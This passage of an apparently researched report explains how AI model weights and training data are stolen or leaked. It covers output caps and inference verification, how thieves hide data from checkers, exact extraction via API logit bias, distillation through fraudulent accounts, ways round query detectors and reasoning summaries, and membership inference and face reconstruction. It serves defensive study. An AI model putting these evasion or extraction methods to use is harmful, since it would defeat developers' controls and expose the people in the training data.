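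A developer that uses a model only for its own research can set much stricter limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, puts every machine that handles the weights inside a closed zone. Hardware at the edge of the zone caps the outgoing traffic, so the cap holds even if every alarm fails. The developer can reduce outgoing traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by having the model send out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. Anything too big for the cap has to leave on encrypted drives.

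Thiergart and colleagues accept that their cap might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because such training normally requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. They also say the cap works only if the model is much bigger than the outputs it has to send. A busy public chatbot may not meet that condition.

### Checking answers by computing them again

If a large volume of text has to leave the data centre, the owner can check whether the model really wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and can change any answer before it goes out, while a partner outside can send any prompts. It also assumes that a separate, trusted server can check the answers.

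At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number. A starting value called a seed determines all the random numbers, so someone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. To run the check, the owner logs each prompt, answer and seed, and the trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If the thief wrote "large" where the model would have picked "big", the logged and recomputed answers differ.

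Honest answers do not match perfectly either. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with how busy the machine is. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding could change which token the model chose at about 2 percent of positions. Their checker estimates how likely it is that rounding alone produced each token and flags the unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid flags can hide data only where more than one token would pass. With two acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions, the thief can hide one bit in every 50 tokens, compared with about 16 bits per token if any token could be sent.

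The measured result fell short of this ideal, but on Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models tested, less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing capacity was left for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as slowing theft more than 200-fold, so that stealing a 1 TB model through roughly 1 TB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one.

That figure overstates the protection for two reasons. It assumes that nobody can compress the weights, and sixteenfold compression would cut 200 days to less than two weeks. It also compares the checker with no defence at all, which lets the thief fill every answer with raw weights, but a simple filter for gibberish would catch that. The thief in Brown and colleagues' model hides about 5 bits in each word of readable text. The checker would reduce that to about 0.1 bits per word, slowing the thief roughly 50-fold.

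The false alarm rate is less certain because the paper gives two figures, below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in a later passage. The graphs measure false alarms in percent, which suggests that the lower figure is right. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, but only one such answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate. At either rate, a single flagged token proves nothing, so the owner has to look for patterns across many answers, accounts or machines.

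Checking takes fairly little computing, since a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one, and the owner needs to check only a sample. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the thief cannot tell which answers will be checked, alter the logs, take over the checking server or choose the seeds. A thief who chooses the seeds can hide a message in that choice, and every answer will still pass the check.

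Rinberg and colleagues leave out thefts that don't use the model's text output. An attacker could use a side channel, such as sending replies slightly early or late to encode data, or copy the weights from a backup or a developer's machine. Someone inside the building could also steal a drive, since 2 TB fits on one the size of a pocket, so the hardware needs separate protection.

### Datasets and faces are easier to move

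These defences work best for a huge file that is useless unless the thief gets nearly all of it. Databases of people are often much smaller, and even a small part of one is valuable.

| Stolen file | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 23 days |
| The same model, compressed sixteenfold | 125 GB | 1.4 days |
| Face templates of 100 million people | 205 GB | 2.4 days |
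| Face templates of one million people | 2 GB | 34 minutes |

A thief who loses the connection halfway through copying a model probably has nothing that works, but one who has copied half of a face database can already search for half the people in it. Quick detection therefore does less to protect data than to protect models. 杨 reports that Fireworks noticed the intrusion of 24 October the same day, but the intruders had already reached customers' data.

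A face search service could set a much lower limit on outgoing data than a chatbot could, because each search returns only a few names and scores. A service that handled 100,000 searches a day and sent out 1,000 bytes for each would send 100 MB a day. If that were the limit, a thief who used all of it would need more than five years to copy the templates of 100 million people. But the thief could still copy the templates of nearly 50,000 people every day, and those of a few hundred particular people would take up less than 1 MB.

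Photographs and video take up more space, so limits on outgoing data slow their theft more. The 4 TB that hackers claimed to have taken from Mercor would take 46 days to send at 1 megabyte per second. A thief who wanted only the faces and controlled the victim's machines could run a face recognition model on them and send out just one template and one name for each person.

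## Can a model be copied without breaking in?

In model extraction, a thief uses a model as a customer and builds a copy from its answers to chosen inputs. If the model is simple, the thief can calculate every weight from the answers to a few dozen questions. Known attacks of this kind recover only a small part of a large language model, but the thief can also train a second model on the first one's answers until it behaves much like the first.

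### Solving for the weights

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that turns a few numbers into the probability of a yes. A lender might use one to estimate, from a borrower's income and debts, the chance that the borrower will repay. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the formula is

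p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

Anyone who sees the exact p can undo the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. Three queries give the model back:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
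|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced this attack and began the modern study of model extraction. Earlier theorists had mostly considered attackers who see only a yes or a no, but the commercial services of 2016 returned precise probabilities. The researchers trained their own models to stand in for a victim's and needed 41 queries on average to copy one exactly, which would cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred.

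Small neural networks take more work to copy because their equations aren't linear. The attacker starts with random weights and adjusts them until the copy's answers match the original's. For a network with 2,225 weights, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original on 99.99 percent of random inputs. A later survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), reports that equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per weight and requires the attacker to know the model's architecture.

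### One layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact weights from commercial language models for the first time, though only from the last layer. That layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA-65B, for example, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. Every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 8,192 columns of weights, so after about 8,192 random prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can find h, the model's width, by counting the independent lists. Singular value decomposition then recovers the layer itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix.

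Commercial services did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a "logit bias" to any token's score. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. They took the difference between each token's log probability and the reference token's, subtracted the bias, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

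Extracting the complete last layer cost the researchers $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. To protect the weights of the much more popular gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the layer's width for two versions, at a cost of $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the width was right and asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of the width, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

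OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack is ten times cheaper when one query can both set a bias and return probabilities, so forbidding that combination makes it much more expensive. The attack would still be possible, because the researchers also found versions that don't need probabilities. Replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens would stop it, but some customers have legitimate uses for the bias.

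### Why thieves copy behaviour instead

In LLaMA-65B, the last layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, whose calculations are not linear. Text inputs add to the difficulty, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a number, to see how the output responds. Even at one query per weight, copying a model with a trillion weights would take a trillion queries, or more than 900 years at 3 million a day.

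A competitor rarely needs a model's exact weights, only a model that does the same work about as well, which distillation can provide. The competitor writes many prompts, collects the stronger model's answers, and fine-tunes its own model to make those answers more probable. The competitor can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then train the weaker model on those grades. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

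Someone who copies a model without breaking in still needs a base model, chips and engineers, but saves much of the cost of learning how to make a base model good at difficult tasks.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

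Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and reports from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced the request data to particular researchers. Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The prompts were also suspicious in bulk, because tens of thousands of them were variations on one request, aimed at the same narrow skill.

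Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution. It also competes with the accused firms and used the announcement to argue for US limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress that month. Just Security quotes OpenAI as describing DeepSeek employees who wrote code to collect answers automatically and hid their requests behind third-party routers. OpenAI has the same commercial interest, but its account strengthens the evidence because the two companies have separate logs.

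In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reported. The totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are larger still:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
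|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These counts don't measure how much each company copied. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company to collect what customers typed.

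According to the same account, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, was using what looked like Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance of a single person, with video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, but the material went to Anthropic, an American company. Unauthorised distillation can therefore expose people's data without a break-in.

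### Replies and government measures

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

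Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made that accusation in a memo on 23 April. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with US developers. He also argued that distilled models rest on "fragile foundations" because better detection could cut off the supply of answers, as Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 5 June the president told agencies in a memorandum to work with companies against distillation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

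On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They said DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it obtained by distillation. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment.

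Penalties have been slower to come. In June the US was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but Uren reports that it held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts distillation. Anthropic says that developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called distillation essential to developing and evaluating models. Caixin Global reports that the signatories asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Their defence of the method is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts.

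Breach of contract is the easier claim to support, because Anthropic's terms and regional limits prohibited this use. Paying with stolen cards or registering under a false identity is also fraud, regardless of how the answers are used. The contract argument is weaker against a company that buys transcripts from a vendor, since that company may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

Those who call distillation theft point to the scale of the campaigns and their focus on the most valuable skills. But no weights or code left Anthropic's servers, and the copiers received the same kind of answers the company sells to other customers. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. For now, the claims of fraud and breach of contract are stronger than the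 claim of theft.

### Copying a face recognition service

Face recognition services also return numbers. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised 40 people and gave a probability for each. The model had 412,160 weights, and they used 41,216 queries to make a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by about a thousandth. The queries would take less than an hour, and the calculation took ten hours. The researchers could then use the copy to reconstruct all 40 faces.

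That model could choose only among 40 fixed people, while current systems compare face templates. In principle, a service that reports the exact cosine similarity of any two photographs is vulnerable to a related attack. The similarities give the angles between the templates, and those angles determine how the templates are arranged, except for a rotation or reflection that doesn't affect the scores. For templates of 512 numbers, an attacker could compare 512 suitable photographs with one another, which takes 130,816 comparisons, and then work out the template of any further photograph with 512 more. The attacker would then train a network to produce those templates directly from photographs.

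Training on 100,000 photographs would take about 51 million comparisons, so the attack would be slow and easy to notice. Services make it even harder if they use their own scoring scale, round their scores or report only the best matches. But a copy could be very useful to a thief who already has a database of stolen templates but not the model that made them. Several hundred known faces from the database would be enough to work out the rotation that aligns the copy's templates with the stolen ones, and the thief could then use the copy to search the rest.

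### Coarser answers, limits and identity checks

A provider can give less precise answers. If the lender's model rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, the three queries above would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.8 and −0.8 instead of 2 and −1. More queries would reduce the error.

A lender that answers only yes or no reveals less, but an attacker can still vary an input until the answer flips. This happens at x₁ = −0.25 when x₂ is 0, and at x₂ = 0.5 when x₁ is 0. The line through those two points separates every yes from every no, so the attacker has the lender's whole decision rule, though not its probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on services that give only yes-or-no answers took up to 100 times as many queries as attacks on those that return probabilities, but the copies still matched on more than 99 percent of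 inputs.

A chatbot's provider cannot round off its text, but it can withhold the chatbot's reasoning. Claude now gives customers only a summary of its reasoning, with an encrypted reference to the full version. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common way of making Claude reveal it. The three US agencies suggest that providers also quietly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

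Per-account rate limits do little to stop copying through thousands of accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges reported in Anthropic's June letter average about 26 per account per day, which is normal for someone who uses a chatbot at work. A cap low enough to prevent this would also interrupt paying customers' ordinary use.

Providers can make it harder to open so many accounts by checking identities, and Anthropic now bans suspicious accounts that fail a check. But Uren describes a trade in getting around such checks. Suppliers offer foreign phone numbers and forged documents, and when those fail, they travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass the check in person. Chinese customers can still pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because resellers also sell logs of the conversations to model makers. Students, programmers and hobbyists buy access this way too,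 so the trade would survive without the companies that distil.

Strong safeguards on one model can also push copiers to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu wanted Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another US developer's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

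### Watching the queries

Another defence is to look for queries that seem designed to copy the model. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a well-known detector called PRADA, which raises an alarm if the gaps between a client's successive queries do not follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. PRADA needs at least 50 queries from a client to check for this pattern. The target was a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the attacker had 2,500 queries to copy it.

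| How the attacker sent the queries | What the detector watched | Attack queries flagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one client | Each client separately | 46.2% | 100% |
| From 400 clients in turn | Each client separately | 0% | None |
| From 400 clients in turn | All clients together | 83.1% | 100% |
| From 400 clients, hidden in 99% ordinary traffic | All clients together | 99.3% | 1% |

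With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, too few for the detector to begin its test. Pooling all the traffic exposed the attack again until the attacker added ordinary queries. The apparent success in the last row is no better than an operator would achieve by picking queries at random, since only 1 percent of the traffic was hostile.

Hiding 2,500 queries this way means sending about 250,000, which would be expensive for someone copying a frontier model. Proxy services avoid the expense because their other customers supply the ordinary traffic and pay for it. Anthropic found one network that mixed distillation with unrelated requests in this way.

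The percentages come from one detector and one very small model, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot provider would miss an attack. Client-by-client monitoring has a more general weakness, because any test that needs a minimum number of queries fails if every client stays below it. Anthropic caught its copiers largely by linking accounts through payments, timing and request data, which PRADA does not use. It is not known how many campaigns Anthropic missed. Providers can also plant watermarks that show up in copies, but these only help to prove copying afterwards.

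Schwarzer and colleagues recommend that defenders stop relying on traffic statistics, which an attacker can shape at will. They propose keeping a running record of queries from all clients and estimating how much they have together revealed about the model, but they did not build such a system. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling everyone's queries creates serious privacy risks. The pool would also give intruders another collection of private conversations to steal.

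## What can a model reveal about the people in its training data?

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusted to fit particular examples, and traces of those examples remain in the weights a thief copies, even without the original photographs or documents. An attacker can sometimes use membership inference to tell whether a certain record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs what a person in the data looks like. The most direct leak is memorisation, where a model reproduces a training example almost exactly.

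### Testing for one record

Because training makes the right answer more probable for each training example, a model tends to be more confident about those examples than about similar examples it wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) used this difference to attack commercial prediction services. The researchers trained a second model to predict, from a service's answers alone, whether a record was in the service's training data.

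A simpler attack uses the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The attacker treats every record with a loss below some threshold as a member of the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a classifier of small everyday pictures. The attack was right 60 percent of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members. Many of those pictures were so easy that any competent model would have given the correct label a high probability, even without training on them.

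Carlini and colleagues' own attack, a likelihood-ratio test, allows for how easy each record is:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" of the same kind as the target on similar data. Half of them have the record in their training data and half do not.
2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)), the conversion that exposed the lender's weights. The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
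3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

Suppose the converted confidence in a photograph averages 6 with training and 3 without, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's value is 5.5, the ratio is

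e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

This confidence value is 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as it is if the photograph was not. For an easier photograph, where the model's confidence averages 5.5 whether or not the photograph was in the training data, the same value would be no evidence of membership.

The likelihood-ratio attack requires training many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets, which takes about a day for small images, at six minutes per model. A version that needs less computation trains the shadow models in advance, without the records being tested, and finds at most a fifth fewer members of the training set. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks the likelihood-ratio attack as the best available when the attacker can train enough shadow models. *Membership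 Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that this is often impractical for language models.

### A million candidates

Suppose an attacker has a million candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. An attack that finds 10 percent of those 1,000 at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent correctly flags 100 records. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000, so only about one flag in 11 is right. The attacker has still cut a million candidates to about 1,100, which may be few enough to check by other means. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the attack would wrongly flag almost 100,000 records.

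For this reason Carlini and colleagues want researchers to report how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate. Their own results show how misleading average accuracy can be:

| Training data | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Members found at 0.001% | Accuracy on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 categories) | 8.4% | 2.2% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 categories) | 27.6% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
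| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text) | 1.4% | 0.09% | 65.6% |

The attack is slightly more accurate on the text than on the CIFAR-10 pictures, but at a 0.1 percent false positive rate it finds only a sixth as many members. The simple loss threshold found no members of either picture dataset at these rates. A stricter threshold misses more members but can still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the million-candidate search would yield 84 members and 999 mistakes at the looser setting, and 22 members and about 10 mistakes at the stricter one.

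These attacks need only the model's probabilities (black-box access), and researchers disagree about how much having the weights too (white-box access) would help. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived a best possible attack that depends only on the loss, which would make black-box access as good as white-box. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the derivation fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and built an attack that uses the weights. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still considers black-box attacks nearly as effective, and white-box attacks often unrealistic because attackers rarely have the weights.

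Someone who steals a model has its parameters, and *Stolen Memories* (2019) names a security breach as one way to get them. Having the parameters probably helps a thief run more tests more than it improves the accuracy of each one. A thief can test whether each of a million records was in the training data, without the query limits or rounded outputs that a service might impose.

### When being on the list is the secret

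Knowing that a person is in the training data matters most when everyone in the data has something sensitive in common. If a hospital trains a model only on scans of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

Similarly, a security service might fine-tune a face model on a watchlist of photographs of suspected foreign agents. A rival service that stole the model could test photographs of its own officers to find out which of them are under suspicion. It would have far fewer than a million candidates to test. If it had 200 officers and 20 were on the list, the attack in the example above would find two of the 20 on average, and the chance of wrongly flagging anyone would be only about one in six. The rival could then recall the officers it flagged.

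However, the test checks whether a particular photograph was in the training data, so the rival would need the photographs the security service used. These may be surveillance pictures that the rival has never had. Most face recognition systems also keep the watchlist in the gallery, not in the training data, so testing their models reveals nothing about who is on it.

### Reconstructing a face from a name

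Model inversion works most directly on a face classifier, which assigns a probability to each person on a fixed list. The attacker picks a person on the list and, without needing a photograph of them, searches for an image that makes that person's probability as high as possible.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed faces from classifiers trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. The attack began with a blank image and repeatedly changed all the pixels in the direction that most increased the probability the classifier assigned to the target person. It took 1.4 seconds per face on the simplest of the three classifiers.

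To test whether the resulting faces were recognisable, the researchers showed them to online workers next to five photographs. The workers had to pick the same person or answer that the person was absent. With the simplest classifier, they answered correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with just under 20 percent for guessing. When the person was among the photographs, workers picked the right one up to 87 percent of the time, and the most reliable workers reached nearly 95 percent accuracy overall. The two more complex networks produced fainter or blurrier faces, which workers identified less accurately.

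The white-box version of Fredrikson and colleagues' attack used the model's weights to calculate how to change the image at each step. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has to estimate each change by altering one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. Reconstructions from the simplest classifier looked just as good this way, but the researchers estimated that reconstructing one face from either of the other two classifiers would take 50 to 80 days. When they rounded the simplest classifier's probabilities to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face.

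### Adding a face generator

Searching pixel by pixel works badly on deep networks, because many patterns that look nothing like a face can also raise the target's probability. *The Secret Revealer*, published in 2020, got around this by searching only among realistic faces. It used a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z). The attacker looks for the z that minimises

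−ln p(target | G(z)) + λR(z).

The first term is small when the stolen model assigns a high probability to the picture showing the target. R(z) is small when the picture is plausible under the generator, and λ sets the weight given to plausibility.

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version called PPA. It generates random faces and keeps those the model gives the highest target probability. It then adjusts each face's z to raise that probability further, and finally discards any face whose score falls when the picture is slightly transformed.

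Attackers without the weights usually need more queries and succeed less often, according to *PPO-MI* (2025), but newer attacks need fewer queries. The attack in *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a substitute model to guide the search and outperformed earlier black-box attacks with about 5 percent of their queries. Hiding the probabilities does not stop inversion. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the label the model outputs and works out which way to adjust the picture by nudging it until the label changes.

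### Success rates, with and without defences

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested PPA on classifiers trained on FaceScrub and CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. They counted an attempt as a success if a separate classifier, trained on the same people, ranked the target first. They compared standard PPA with versions that used a different formula for the first term and took steps ten times as large.

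| Target model | Standard attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, no defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| CelebA, no defence | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| FaceScrub, Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| FaceScrub, Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub, negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The last three models had been trained in ways that seemed to resist inversion. Much of that resistance disappeared when the attacker changed two settings, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was badly tuned.

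Zhang and colleagues found one reason such defences fail. They studied three, including negative label smoothing, and found that the defended models were highly confident about almost any face, including strangers' faces. The search therefore reaches a near-perfect score early and stops, far from the target's real appearance. A thief who has the weights can divide the model's internal scores by a larger constant, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. When the researchers did this, attack success rose from 29 to 84 percent.

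False confidence also makes a model less useful. An undefended model gave strangers' faces an average top probability of 0.42, compared with 0.90 for a model trained with negative label smoothing. A watchlist system built on the second model would keep wrongly matching passers-by to people on the list.

Zhang and colleagues prefer Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels. In their tests on FaceScrub, it reduced the success rate of the standard PPA attack from 85.9 to 10.9 percent and lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than two points. But Smith and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded 90.6 percent of the time against a model trained with Mixup. Their model was easier to attack from the start, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a defender should not rely on the 10.9 percent figure until someone has tried an adapted attack on the same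 model.

### Do the faces look like the targets?

All these rates depend on whether a classifier identifies the reconstructed face as the target. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that these identifications are often wrong. They rescored 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset by giving Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asking whether they showed the same person. Every combination scored below 80 percent, although several had scored above 90 percent by the usual method.

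| Attack | Target photographs | Generator's training pictures | Usual score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

FFHQ is a collection of ordinary portrait photographs, and MetFaces consists of faces from works of art.

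Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the search method, which can raise the target's probability with patterns that don't resemble the person. A second classifier trained on the same people tends to respond to the same patterns. In one test, the usual classifier accepted 89 percent of the reconstructions that had failed to capture the target's identity, but fewer than 1 percent of ordinary photographs of strangers.

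When Gemini compared real photographs, it recognised the same person 94 percent of the time and wrongly matched different people 4 percent of the time. These error rates are too low to explain a fall from 91 to 28 percent, but they make the MetFaces generator's 1.6 percent indistinguishable from zero.

Smith and colleagues found that the usual score can also be too low. They rescored the same pictures with a classifier trained to rely more on visible features. The standard attack's success rate fell from 82 to 46 percent for the undefended FaceScrub model, but rose from 43 to 90 percent for a model that itself relied on visible features. Human judges are a better guide to whether people would recognise a face, but few recent studies use them. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), people accepted 53 to 61 percent of reconstructions from models that process both pictures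 and text, though one of the three datasets was of dogs. Current attacks often produce a recognisable face, but at rates well below the highest published ones.

### A likeness or a photograph?

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) argues that model inversion produces a typical example of whatever the label covers, rather than recovering training data. If the label is "woman", the result is a generic female face, which reveals nothing about any particular woman in the data. Faces labelled by person are the exception. Every picture under such a label shows the same person, so the typical example looks like that person.

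The objection is right about what inversion recovers, but the people a face classifier is trained to recognise are still at risk. In Fredrikson and colleagues' experiment, the photographs of the target in the line-up had not been in the training data. Workers recognised the person anyway, so the attack had recovered a general likeness. Someone who wants to know what the person behind a label looks like can use that likeness without the original photograph.

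It is harder to tell how much of the face comes from the generator. In the usual tests, the generator cannot simply be reproducing the target from its own training data, because it is trained on FFHQ, which has no people in common with FaceScrub or CelebA, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes. Fredrikson and colleagues also got recognisable faces without any generator. But the choice of generator matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that the same attack on the same CelebA classifier did far better with a generator trained on other CelebA pictures than with one trained on FFHQ.

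The stolen model seems to supply clues about the person's features, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever is common in its own training pictures. The thief cannot tell which features came from which source, because a wrong face looks as sharp and natural as a right one and the model may give both equally high confidence scores. Like a police sketch, a reconstruction can therefore narrow a search but can also lead to the wrong person.

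### Pictures that a model repeats

A model that generates pictures can sometimes reproduce a photograph from its training data. Diffusion models, the usual kind, start with random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture. They learn to do this by removing noise added to training pictures, and if one picture occurs many times in the data, a model may learn to rebuild it.

In 2023 researchers extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion through its ordinary inputs and outputs. They chose captions of pictures that occurred many times in the training data and, as *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) recounts, generated 500 images from each caption. If many of the 500 are nearly identical despite different starting noise, the model has probably memorised the picture. Removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorisation.

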